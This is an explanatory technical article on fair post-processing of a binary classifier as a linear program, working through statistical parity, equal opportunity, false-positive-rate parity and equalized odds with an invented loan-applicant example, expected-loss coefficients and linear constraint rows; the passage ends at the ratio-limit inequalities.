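# Fair post-processing of a classifier as a linear program: statistical parity, equal opportunity, false-positive-rate parity and equalized odds

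## Background: group error rates, post-processing and linear programs

Fair post-processing adjusts the yes/no answers of a trained classifier to meet a fairness criterion across groups of people, without changing the classifier. It changes some answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the answer and the person's group. Finding the best probabilities means solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. The method comes from algorithmic fairness, a branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and criminal justice affect different groups.

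### A classifier and its errors

A binary classifier is a rule that takes the available facts about a person and returns "yes" or "no" as a guess about an outcome that nobody can observe yet. For example, a bank might use income, credit history and similar facts to predict whether an applicant would repay a loan, and lend to those for whom the classifier returns "yes". Applicants who would in fact repay are called positives, and those who would default are called negatives.

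Calling repayment the positive outcome is a convention. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in their textbook chapter *Classification* that people who build tools for spotting high-risk cases commonly call the undesirable outcome positive, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative".

Setting answers against outcomes sorts people into four cells, which make up the confusion table. Take an invented population of 1,000 loan applicants in two groups:

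| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (would repay, got a "yes") | 240 | 60 |
| False negatives (would repay, got a "no") | 60 | 40 |
| False positives (would default, got a "yes") | 60 | 30 |
| True negatives (would default, got a "no") | 240 | 270 |
| Everyone | 600 | 400 |

The classifier makes 190 errors, 120 in group A and 70 in group B. That is 20% of group A and 17.5% of group B, so the overall error rate is slightly lower in group B. The comparison changes for false-positive and false-negative rates, because they have different denominators.

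| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | positives as a share of the group | 300/600 = 0.5 | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| Selection rate | share of the group that gets a "yes" | 300/600 = 0.5 | 90/400 = 0.225 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of positives who get a "yes" | 240/300 = 0.8 | 60/100 = 0.6 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of positives who get a "no" | 60/300 = 0.2 | 40/100 = 0.4 |
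| False positive rate (FPR) | share of negatives who get a "yes" | 60/300 = 0.2 | 30/300 = 0.1 |

TPR and FNR add up to one. In this population, an applicant in B who would repay is twice as likely to be refused as one in A who would, and the plain error count does not show this difference. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) gives the selection rate as base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR, which for group B is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225.

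### Four fairness criteria

Let Y be the true outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), Ŷ the answer (1 for a "yes") and G the group. Each of the four criteria requires one or two of the rates to be equal across groups, and the example population meets none of them.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, asks for equal selection rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Defenders of statistical parity hold that all groups have an equal claim to whatever the decision hands out, so loans or jobs should go to each group in proportion to its size. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections, which they trace to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender could choose carefully in group A and carelessly in group B and still satisfy parity, as long as the selection rates matched. This can happen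 without malice if the lender has too little training data on group B. Barocas and colleagues add that the badly chosen borrowers then do worse, which gives their group a poor track record. Second, statistical parity can rule out a perfect classifier. Here, a perfect classifier would select half of group A and a quarter of group B, which violates parity. The actual selection rates, 0.5 and 0.225, differ by only a little more than the base rates do.

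Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, asks for equal true positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Under equal opportunity, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. A perfect classifier always satisfies the criterion, but the example fails because its true-positive rates are 0.8 and 0.6. The criterion protects only the positives, the people who would repay. As Hardt and colleagues note, it places no requirement on decisions about people who will default, so a lender could approve future defaulters freely in one group and hardly ever in the other. If a default ruins the borrower, equal opportunity does not account for that harm.

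False-positive-rate parity, or predictive equality, covers exactly those people:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

In the example, the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.1. False-positive-rate parity owes much of its prominence to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. There, a "yes" means "high risk", and a false positive is someone the tool flags who does not reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica implicitly used equal false positive rates as its standard when it criticised COMPAS in 2016. The standard is appealing because no group should bear more than its share of false alarms. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS had unequal false positive and false negative rates across the range of cutoffs for "high risk". Its scores were nevertheless roughly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score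 reoffended at about the same rate in each group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that even a tool that is accurate about risk should be expected to have unequal error rates whenever the distribution of risk differs between groups. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and lends to everyone above 50%. In one group, 100 people have a 60% chance and 100 have a 20% chance. On average 120 of them would default, and 40 of those 120 get loans, a false positive rate of one third. In another group, 50 people have a 60% chance and 150 have a 20% chance, so 20 of 140 defaulters get loans, a false positive rate of one seventh. The rates differ even though the lender judged every applicant's risk correctly and applied the same rule to all. Equalizing them would mean treating some applicants as riskier or safer than they are.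 Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equality of false positive rates does not track fairness at all. The argument from risk distributions also counts against requiring equal true positive rates. Barocas and colleagues reply that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the mistakes, often a group that is already at a disadvantage. The two sides disagree about whether fairness is a property of the rule or of how its errors are distributed, a question that calculation cannot settle.

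Equalized odds asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates at once. In symbols, for both y = 1 and y = 0:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

Equalized odds is also called "conditional procedure accuracy equality" and "disparate mistreatment" (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026). Hardt and colleagues value it because a classifier cannot satisfy it by working well only for the majority. The group with the worst predictions limits what the lender can achieve for everyone, so the lender has a reason to collect better data on that group.

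Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe the same mechanism as "levelling down", in which equality comes from making the better-served group worse off. Equalizing true positive rates, one of the two conditions of equalized odds, is enough to produce it. If group A's true positive rate is lowered from 0.8 to 0.6 to match group B's, sixty more people in A who would have repaid are refused loans, and nobody in B gains one. In cancer screening, the equivalent would be missing more tumours in one group to match the rate in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in practice, and would rather set a minimum acceptable rate for every group.

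Nor can a lender simply adopt all four criteria. Under equalized odds the groups share one TPR and one FPR, so by the formula for the selection rate their selection rates differ by

(0.5 − 0.25) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning that people who would repay and people who would default are equally likely to get a "yes". So when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if its answers don't help predict who will repay.

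### Where post-processing fits

Developers can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training procedure, usually by adding a fairness constraint to the objective. Post-processing changes only the finished model's predictions.

Post-processing may not be the best place to start. Barocas and colleagues observe that intervening during training can give the most accurate results, since the developer can take the fairness criterion into account while optimising the classifier. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) propose a post-processing method in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, but recommend collecting more representative data and retraining wherever possible. However, a bank that buys a classifier from a vendor usually has neither the training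 data nor the code, and retraining may cost too much even for a firm that has both. Closed commercial language models are a newer example of limited access. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) point out in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* that these models expose only their output text and, at best, the associated probabilities, so fairness methods that tune the model's weights do not apply. Users can instruct the model to treat groups equally, but the results are inconsistent, and when an instruction fails, users can do little except try other instructions.

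The incentive argument for equalized odds is also much weaker when the model is frozen, because a buyer who cannot improve the classifier can only switch vendors or accept the losses from unequal errors.

The base classifier is the unchanged model, and its output is the original prediction. The post-processed classifier, which Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor, gives a final answer that depends only on the original prediction, the group and chance. With two groups and two possible predictions, there are four combinations, so four numbers, called mixing probabilities, describe the whole rule. For each group, p1 is the chance of a final "yes" after an original "yes", and p0 is the chance of a final "yes" after an original "no". Setting p1 = 1 and p0 = 0 in both groups leaves every answer unchanged.

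To choose the four numbers, we need the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and groups, which the eight counts in the confusion table give for the example. In practice, these counts come from a sample of past cases with known outcomes. After the numbers are chosen, each new decision requires only the original prediction and the person's group label. Income and credit history are not needed again, which helps where privacy matters. A common objection to the method is that it explicitly uses the group label, which is unavoidable in this form.

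A lender who refuses everyone satisfies all four criteria, because the selection rate, TPR and FPR are zero in both groups, but makes 400 errors instead of 190. The task is therefore to find the mixing probabilities that minimize expected loss while satisfying the chosen criterion. The loss is a weighted count of errors, with one weight for false positives and another for false negatives.

### Linear programs

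A linear program is the problem of choosing values for variables to minimize a linear function, subject to linear equalities and inequalities. A linear expression is a sum of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number, so 2x + 3y is linear, but xy and x² are not.

A linear program with two variables can be drawn in the plane. For example, suppose we minimise 2x + 3y, where x and y each lie between 0 and 1 and x + y ≥ 1. The bounds on x and y form a square, and the inequality keeps its upper right half, a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The points where 2x + 3y takes a given value form a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. If we slide one of these lines towards lower values, the last point of the triangle it touches is the corner (1, 0), where 2x + 3y = 2. If the lines were parallel to an edge of the triangle, every point on that edge, including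 its corners, might be optimal.

Adding the equation x = y reduces the triangle to the segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), where the lowest objective value is 2.5. A fairness criterion likewise restricts the allowed mixing probabilities, so the lowest objective value under the criterion cannot be lower than the lowest without it.

Linear programs are easy to solve because their constraints have straight boundaries. The region they enclose has no dents, so any local optimum, meaning a point that no small step can improve, is the best point in the whole region. Algorithms with guaranteed polynomial running time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, have existed for decades; Morina and colleagues cite Narendra Karmarkar's from 1984. Solvers are still getting faster, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial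 Optimization*, mention the growing use of graphics processors for linear programs. Fair post-processing hardly needs graphics processors, because its programs are tiny. Two groups give four unknowns, and when Morina and colleagues divided census records by gender, two age bands and five categories of race, the resulting 20 groups gave only 40.

### Origins of the method

Researchers in educational testing debated similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. Barocas and colleagues credit Robert Thorndike with an early form of post-processing. In 1971, he proposed using different cutoffs for different groups so that the share of each group selected would match the share with positive outcomes.

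The linear program dates from 2016, when Hardt and colleagues defined equalized odds and equal opportunity and proved that the best derived predictor under equalized odds solves a linear program in four variables. Equal opportunity leads to the same program with one fewer equation. They worked with two groups and noted that the proof extends to more. They rejected statistical parity, so they gave no program for it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, a 2026 paper on conflicts between fairness criteria, describes this kind of post-processing as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates, often as a first step before pursuing other goals.

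Morina and colleagues (2019, revised 2020) extended the program to all four criteria and to any number of groups, including groups defined by several attributes at once, such as black women. They also replaced strict equality with a limit on the ratio between any two groups' rates, and let users impose several criteria at once, each with its own limit.

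## How mixing probabilities set the error rates and the expected loss

Suppose the lender keeps each of group B's original "yes" answers with probability p1 = 0.9 and changes each "no" to a "yes" with probability p0 = 0.2. Of the 300 people in B who would default, 30 had a "yes" and 270 had a "no". On average, 27 of the 30 keep their "yes" and 54 of the 270 gain one, so the new false positive rate is 81/300 = 0.27. Of the 100 who would repay, 60 had a "yes" and 40 had a "no". On average, 54 + 8 = 62 of them get a loan, so the new true positive rate is 62/100 = 0.62.

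### The rate equations

The same count works for any group and any mixing probabilities. Let Ŷ be the original prediction and Ỹ the final decision. By definition, the new false positive rate in group g is

new FPR = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

Everyone in the group who would default had either an original "yes" or an original "no", so this probability splits into two parts:

new FPR = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Y = 0, G = g) × Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)
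+ Pr(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = 0, Y = 0, G = g) × Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = g)

The right-hand factors are the original FPR and 1 − FPR. The left-hand factors are the chances of a final "yes" for a future defaulter whose prediction and group we know. The rule looks only at the prediction and the group, so these chances are the same as for anyone else with that prediction in that group, namely p1 and p0. Therefore

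new FPR = p1·FPR + p0·(1 − FPR)

The same steps, applied to refusals among people who would repay, give

new FNR = (1 − p1)·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p0)·FNR

or, in terms of approvals, new TPR = p1·TPR + p0·(1 − TPR). For group B above, the new FNR is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.38, which is one minus 0.62.

The original rates are fixed numbers, so both equations are linear in p1 and p0. Each group's new rates depend only on its own p1 and p0. Morina and colleagues use the same two equations for each group in their many-group version.

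### What the final decision may depend on

Replacing the left-hand factors with p1 and p0 requires the final decision to be independent of the true outcome given the original prediction and the group, an assumption Tang and Zhang (2022) state in *Attainability and Optimality*. Final decisions and outcomes can still be related overall. People who would repay get loans more often than people who would default, because they more often had an original "yes". But among applicants in B with an original "no", those who would repay and those who would default have the same 20% chance of having the decision reversed.

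The lender does not need to test this assumption on data, because it follows from how the rule works. The rule uses two facts and then tosses a weighted coin that has nothing to do with the applicant. The assumption holds even when the original predictions are worthless, because the coin toss is still independent of the outcome. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, are therefore mistaken when they write that weak original predictions violate it, for example when the base classifier guesses at random. Weak predictions restrict which error rates the lender can reach, but the equations still describe those rates correctly.

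The assumption fails if anything else about the applicant affects the final decision. Suppose a loan officer reviews the 310 refusals in group B and reverses 31 of them, one in ten. She reads the files well, so 20 of the reversals go to the 40 people who would repay and 11 to the 270 who would default. With p1 = 1 and p0 = 0.1, the equations give a TPR of 0.64 and an FPR of 0.19, but the actual rates are 0.8 and about 0.14. No single p0 describes her decisions, because she reverses a refusal with probability 0.5 for repayers and about 0.04 for defaulters.

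More commonly, a lender has the score behind the yes/no prediction and bases the final decision on that score. As Tang and Zhang point out, the score generally contains more information about the outcome than the yes/no prediction, so independence given the yes/no prediction no longer holds in general.

### Working back from target rates

A lender may start from the error rates it wants and ask which mixing probabilities produce them. Subtracting the equation for the new FPR from the one for the new TPR gives

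new TPR − new FPR = (p1 − p0) × (TPR − FPR)

If the original TPR and FPR differ, we can divide by their difference, and exactly one pair of numbers fits the target:

p1 − p0 = (new TPR − new FPR) / (TPR − FPR)
p0 = new FPR − (p1 − p0)·FPR

Group A has an original FPR of 0.2 and TPR of 0.8, and its targets are 0.15 and 0.6. Then p1 − p0 = 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 and p0 = 0.15 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0, so p1 = 0.75. The lender refuses a quarter of the people in A whom the classifier originally approved and keeps all the original refusals.

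The formula always returns two numbers, but they may not be probabilities. For example, giving group A exactly group B's original rates, 0.1 and 0.6, would require p0 = −0.07, so no rule of this kind can achieve those rates.

Hardt and colleagues describe the reachable targets geometrically. Plot FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Every reachable point lies in a parallelogram whose corners come from the four rules that use no randomness:

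| Rule | p1 | p0 | New FPR and TPR in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Keep every prediction | 1 | 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Reverse every prediction | 0 | 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

Mixing the rules can achieve any pair of FPR and TPR in the region between the corners. In group A, TPR is four times FPR along the edge from "refuse everyone" to "keep every prediction", so an FPR of 0.1 allows a TPR of at most 0.4, well short of 0.6.

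*FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) uses this inversion. It optimises over the cells of the confusion tables instead of the mixing probabilities. Two groups have eight cells, but the numbers of positives and negatives in each group are fixed, which leaves four free quantities, as many as there are mixing probabilities. The method adds the parallelograms as constraints, finds the best tables, and then recovers the probabilities, called mixing rates in the paper. The objective squares the error rate and the fairness gaps, so the problem is quadratic, but the link between tables and probabilities is the same.

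When the original TPR and FPR are equal, the inversion breaks down. If both equal r, then

new TPR = new FPR = p1·r + p0·(1 − r)

and the parallelogram collapses to the diagonal line on which the two rates are equal. Targets off that line are out of reach, while a target strictly between 0 and 1 on the line generally has infinitely many solutions. For r = 0.3 and a target of 0.3, the lender could keep every prediction, give everyone a 30% chance, or refuse every original "yes" and approve three in seven of the others.

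Predictions whose TPR equals their FPR are uninformative, and randomizing them cannot make them informative. Tang and Zhang prove that if TPR and FPR differ in every group, post-processing can always produce a predictor that satisfies equalized odds and does better than chance. If the two rates were equal in even one group, equalized odds would force the post-processed predictor's TPR to equal its FPR in every group. A group's TPR can be below its FPR, because reversing that group's predictions puts the TPR above the FPR.

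### The expected loss

Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. Morina and colleagues note that this loses no generality, because a lender who wants to reward or penalise correct decisions can adjust the two error costs instead. The notation differs between papers. In Morina and colleagues, who put the true outcome first, l(0,1) is the cost of a false positive, while in Hardt and colleagues, who put the prediction first, it is the cost of a false negative.

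Suppose a group makes up a share w of the population and has base rate b. Its negatives are then a share w(1 − b) of the population and its positives a share wb. Adding up the expected cost of errors over the groups gives

expected loss = sum over groups of w × [c_FP·(1 − b)·new FPR + c_FN·b·new FNR]

Substituting the rate equations and collecting terms gives, for each group:

| Term | Coefficient |
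|---|---|
| p1 | w × [c_FP·(1 − b)·FPR − c_FN·b·TPR] |
| p0 | w × [c_FP·(1 − b)·(1 − FPR) − c_FN·b·(1 − TPR)] |
| constant | w·b·c_FN |

The constants add up to the expected loss from refusing everyone. Each coefficient is the change in that loss from approving everyone with a particular prediction in a particular group. Approving them adds the loss from lending to those who would default and removes the loss from refusing those who would repay.

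If both errors cost 1 and we count people rather than shares, each coefficient is simply the number of defaulters minus the number of repayers:

| Group and original prediction | Would default | Would repay | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "yes" (p1A) | 60 | 240 | −180 |
| A, "no" (p0A) | 240 | 60 | +180 |
| B, "yes" (p1B) | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| B, "no" (p0B) | 270 | 40 | +230 |

The population has 400 people who would repay, so

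expected errors = 400 − 180·p1A + 180·p0A − 30·p1B + 230·p0B

Setting p1 = 1 and p0 = 0 in both groups gives 400 − 180 − 30 = 190, the base classifier's error count. The general formula gives the same coefficients. For example, the coefficient of p1B is 0.4 × (0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.6) = −0.03, or −30 per 1,000 people. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write the objective with the same differences, as shares of the population, and omit the constant, which does not change where the minimum is.

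Lowering p1A to 0.75, as in the target above, raises the expected errors to 235. On average, 75 people in A lose their loans. Of these, 60 would have repaid and 15 would have defaulted, so errors rise by 60 − 15 = 45.

In their proof of Proposition 4.4, Hardt and colleagues treat whether a label is flipped as independent of the prediction and the outcome to show that the objective is linear. This independence is false when the flip probabilities differ. For p1A = 0.75, their calculation gives 236.5 expected errors instead of 235, but the proposition still holds, by the derivation above.

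### What the coefficients imply

Without a fairness criterion, the lender can choose each of the four probabilities separately. To minimize the expected loss, it sets a probability to 1 if that probability's coefficient in the loss is negative and to 0 if the coefficient is positive. In the example this means keeping every original prediction, so no post-processed classifier has fewer than 190 expected errors. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 can be necessary only when a fairness criterion adds equations that link the groups.

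Even without a fairness constraint, keeping the classifier's original predictions is not always best. Morina and colleagues give the exact conditions under which it is. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, the conditions are that, in each group, most people originally predicted "yes" would repay and most people originally predicted "no" would default. In their experiment on US census records, the model was wrong more often than right for one small subgroup, and randomizing its predictions improved performance there.

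Unequal costs can have a much larger effect. Suppose a false positive costs three times as much as a false negative. The coefficient of p1A becomes 3 × 60 − 240 = −60, but that of p1B becomes 3 × 30 − 60 = +30. Without a fairness criterion, the rule that minimizes expected loss now refuses everyone in group B, which lowers the loss from 370 to 340. It starts refusing a group's original "yes" applicants when the cost ratio passes 2 in group B and 4 in group A, because two in three of these applicants would repay in B and four in five in A.

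Even when every error counts equally, refusing all the applicants the classifier originally marked "yes" adds 180 errors in group A but only 30 in group B. B's number is smaller partly because it has fewer such applicants and partly because its predictions are less reliable. When a fairness criterion forces the lender to give something up, giving up approvals in B therefore adds relatively few errors.

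Putzel and Lee instead divide the cost of each error by the share of the population with that group and outcome. In the example, the loss becomes the sum of the two groups' false positive and false negative rates, and the coefficients of p1A and p1B become −0.6 and −0.5. The objective is still linear because the costs are fixed numbers, even if they vary by group. In 936 runs on synthetic data with three possible labels, the resulting rule never predicted one of the labels in 30% of the runs that used the unweighted loss, compared with 0.2% of those that used the weighted loss. Overall accuracy was lower with the weighted loss.

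The coefficients can also allow more than one optimal rule. Adding the same small amount to all four mixing probabilities raises every group's TPR and FPR by that amount, so the gaps between groups do not change. Expected errors change by that amount times the sum of the coefficients. The sum here is 200, the number of defaulters minus the number of repayers, so raising all four probabilities by 0.01 adds two expected errors. Awasthi and colleagues observe that the sum would be zero if half the population were positive. An optimal rule under equalized odds could then be shifted up or down without changing the expected error, as long as all four probabilities stayed between 0 and 1, so two solvers could return different optimal rules.

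### A utility with a fixed cost per "yes"

Some work on fair decisions maximises a utility instead of minimising a loss. Morina and colleagues take one such utility from earlier work by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues:

E[YỸ − cỸ], with c between 0 and 1

Each loan costs the lender c and returns 1 if the borrower repays, so the lender gains 1 − c on a repaid loan, loses c on a default, and gains nothing from a refusal.

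To compare this with a loss, start from a lender who makes no mistakes and so earns 1 − c from every person who would repay. A false negative forgoes 1 − c of that total, and a false positive takes c away from it. Hence

expected utility = (1 − c) × (share of positives) − expected loss

with c_FP = c and c_FN = 1 − c. The lender cannot change the share of positives, so maximising the utility and minimising the loss lead to the same mixing probabilities. This is Proposition 4.3 in Morina and colleagues, who prove it by expanding the utility in terms of the error rates.

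At c = 0.75, a false positive adds three times as much loss as a false negative, as in the case where the lowest-loss rule refuses all of group B. The base classifier approves 390 people, of whom 300 would repay, so the total utility is 300 − 0.75 × 390 = 7.5. Refusing everyone in B leaves 300 approvals and 240 repayers, which raises the utility to 15. Approving a group of applicants increases utility only if the share who would repay exceeds c, and only two thirds of those approved in B would repay.

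The objective would stay linear even if costs varied from person to person. Each mixing probability applies to everyone in one group with the same prediction, and its coefficient is the total cost of giving them all a "yes" minus the total cost of giving them all a "no". If the cost of a default were the size of the loan, for instance, the coefficients would contain sums of money instead of counts of people. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, use the same property on the fairness side, averaging a measure of each person's satisfaction with the decision, which may depend on any of the person's features.

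### More than two labels

Many classifiers choose among more than two labels, such as when a lender predicts whether a borrower will repay on time, repay late or default. With K labels, the two mixing probabilities for each group become a K by K table. The entry in row i and column k is the probability that someone in the group with original prediction k receives final label i.

The derivation is the same as before, except that the original prediction now has K possible values. If Z is the table of original predictions given true outcomes in a group, and P is the table of mixing probabilities, then the chance of final label i for someone whose true outcome is j is

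W(i, j) = P(i, 1)·Z(1, j) + P(i, 2)·Z(2, j) + … + P(i, K)·Z(K, j)

which Putzel and Lee write as the matrix product W = PZ. Suppose that in one group the base classifier's predictions are distributed as follows:

| Original prediction | Would repay on time | Would repay late | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Default | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

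If the lender changes one in five "late" predictions to "on time" and keeps the rest, each column's "on time" entry grows by a fifth of its "late" entry. The final rates are:

| Final label | Would repay on time | Would repay late | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Late | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Default | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

If Z has an inverse, we can also find P from target rates by multiplying the target table by that inverse. The target is reachable if every entry of P lies between 0 and 1. For two labels, Z has an inverse exactly when TPR and FPR differ.

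The loss assigns a penalty to each combination of final label and true outcome, because predicting "on time" for a defaulter may be a far worse mistake than predicting "late". The coefficient of the entry in row i and column k is the total penalty for giving label i to everyone in the group whose original prediction was k. The objective is therefore linear in the table entries. Pichler and colleagues prove that the whole problem is a linear program for any finite set of labels and two groups, even when the base classifier is randomized.

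Each column of a table must add up to one, since everyone gets exactly one final label. That fixes one entry per column, leaving K(K − 1) free variables per group out of K² entries. Two labels leave two free variables, p1 and p0. Putzel and Lee count all the entries when they report the size of their problems, so their figures are higher than the number of free choices:

| Problem | Labels | Groups | Entries | Free variables |
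|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan example | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Bar exam results by race, in Putzel and Lee | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Weight categories by gender, in Putzel and Lee | 5 | 2 | 50 | 40 |

Each table Z also has K² entries to estimate, and Putzel and Lee's adjusted predictions did much worse on new data when the sample was small relative to the number of labels.

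## Writing the four fairness criteria as linear constraints

The expected loss is linear in the mixing probabilities, so a fairness criterion fits into a linear program if it is linear in them too. Each of the four criteria compares a rate in group A with the same rate in group B. These rates have fixed denominators: everyone in the group, its positives or its negatives. The mixing probabilities change only how many of those people get a "yes". (Predictive parity, which compares positive predictive values, divides by the number of approvals, and the mixing probabilities change that number as well.)

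### The constraint rows

Under equal opportunity, the new TPR in A must equal the new TPR in B. Substituting the rate equation on both sides and moving everything to the left gives

TPR_A·p1A + (1 − TPR_A)·p0A − TPR_B·p1B − (1 − TPR_B)·p0B = 0

Solvers store the coefficients of each constraint as one row of a table, so people who work with linear programs often call the constraint itself a row. The row for false-positive-rate parity has the same form:

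FPR_A·p1A + (1 − FPR_A)·p0A − FPR_B·p1B − (1 − FPR_B)·p0B = 0

Equalized odds requires both rows at once, which is why Jiang and Dobriban list it as a "linear pair".

Statistical parity takes one more step, because the selection rate combines the two error rates. With b for the group's base rate,

new selection rate = b·(new TPR) + (1 − b)·(new FPR)
= p1·[b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR] + p0·[b·(1 − TPR) + (1 − b)·(1 − FPR)]

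Here b multiplies the mixing probabilities, but it describes the applicants, and no decision rule changes it. It is a fixed weight, so the expression stays linear. Morina and colleagues prove linearity this way. The first bracket is the group's original selection rate s and the second is 1 − s, which leaves a row like the other two:

s_A·p1A + (1 − s_A)·p0A − s_B·p1B − (1 − s_B)·p0B = 0

For the 1,000 loan applicants, the coefficients are:

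| Rate to equalize | p1A | p0A | p1B | p0B | Left side for the base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 | −0.775 | 0.275 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The left side of each row is the gap between the groups. If we refuse a quarter of the people in A whom the classifier approved (p1A = 0.75) and change nothing else, the true-positive row becomes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This rule therefore satisfies equal opportunity, but it leaves gaps of 0.15 in selection rates and 0.05 in false positive rates.

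### Statistical parity without outcome labels

The lender can find group B's selection rate, 90/400, by counting the classifier's answers, without knowing who would repay. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* presents this as the criterion's main practical advantage, since reliable outcome data are often scarce, and links it to the criterion's use in law and policy. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for assessing organisations that use profiling to pick people for closer investigation. The framework compares each group's share of the positive predictions with its share of the population. In the loan example, group B makes up 40% of the applicants but gets 90 of the 390 approvals, or 23%. The same paper shows that multiplying out and cancelling reduces this test to statistical parity, so it is linear even though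 its denominator contains the total number of approvals.

The lender still needs outcomes for the objective, because the loss coefficients count repayers and defaulters. With no outcome data at all, it could minimise the expected number of changed decisions instead:

300·(1 − p1A) + 300·p0A + 90·(1 − p1B) + 310·p0B

This is linear and requires only the classifier's answers. The drawback is that reversing a correct refusal counts the same as reversing a mistaken one.

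### Limits on the difference

Few users insist on exact equality. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that exact statistical parity sacrifices more accuracy than is reasonable. A common relaxation allows the groups' rates to differ by at most α. With α = 0.05, approval rates of 60% and 56% satisfy the constraint, but 60% and 52% do not. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) defines statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds with such a tolerance, using the same α for both rates in equalized odds.

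An absolute value is not linear, but "the gap is at most 0.05 in size" means the same as two linear inequalities. For equal opportunity they are

−0.05 ≤ 0.8·p1A + 0.2·p0A − 0.6·p1B − 0.4·p0B ≤ 0.05

When false positives and false negatives are weighted equally, the base classifier makes the fewest errors of any rule in the example, so the program returns it unchanged if it already meets the tolerance α. The classifier meets it when α is at least 0.2 under equal opportunity, 0.275 under statistical parity and 0.1 under false-positive-rate parity.

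Random refusals can also reduce a difference without helping anyone. If the lender halves all four mixing probabilities, so that p1 = 0.5 and p0 = 0 in both groups, the true positive rates fall from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.3. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, but repayers in B still have only three quarters of the chance of approval that repayers in A have. When the rates are low, a small difference can still be a large relative disadvantage. The expected errors rise from 190 to 295, so a solver would not choose this rule if another rule met the same limit with fewer expected errors.

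### Limits on the ratio

Morina and colleagues limit the ratio instead. Their condition, ε-differential fairness, extends a definition by James Foulds and colleagues. For every pair of groups g and h, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ (rate in g) / (rate in h) ≤ e^ε

The rate can be any of the three in the table above, and equalized odds applies the condition to both TPR and FPR. Setting ε = 0 requires the groups' rates to be exactly equal, while ε = −log 0.8, about 0.223, requires every group's rate to be at least 80% of any other group's.

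Under the 80% or "four-fifths" rule of US employment law, if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, this generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

A ratio of two linear expressions is not linear. But rates are never negative, so we can multiply out:

rate in g ≤ e^ε × (rate in h)

Once the user has fixed ε, e^ε is just a number, and both sides are linear. If the lender applied the 80% rule to loans, the two inequalities would be

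0.225·p1B + 0.775·p0B − 0.4·p1A − 0.4·p0A ≥ 0
0.5·p1A + 0.5·p0A − 0.18·p1B − 0.62·p0B ≥ 0

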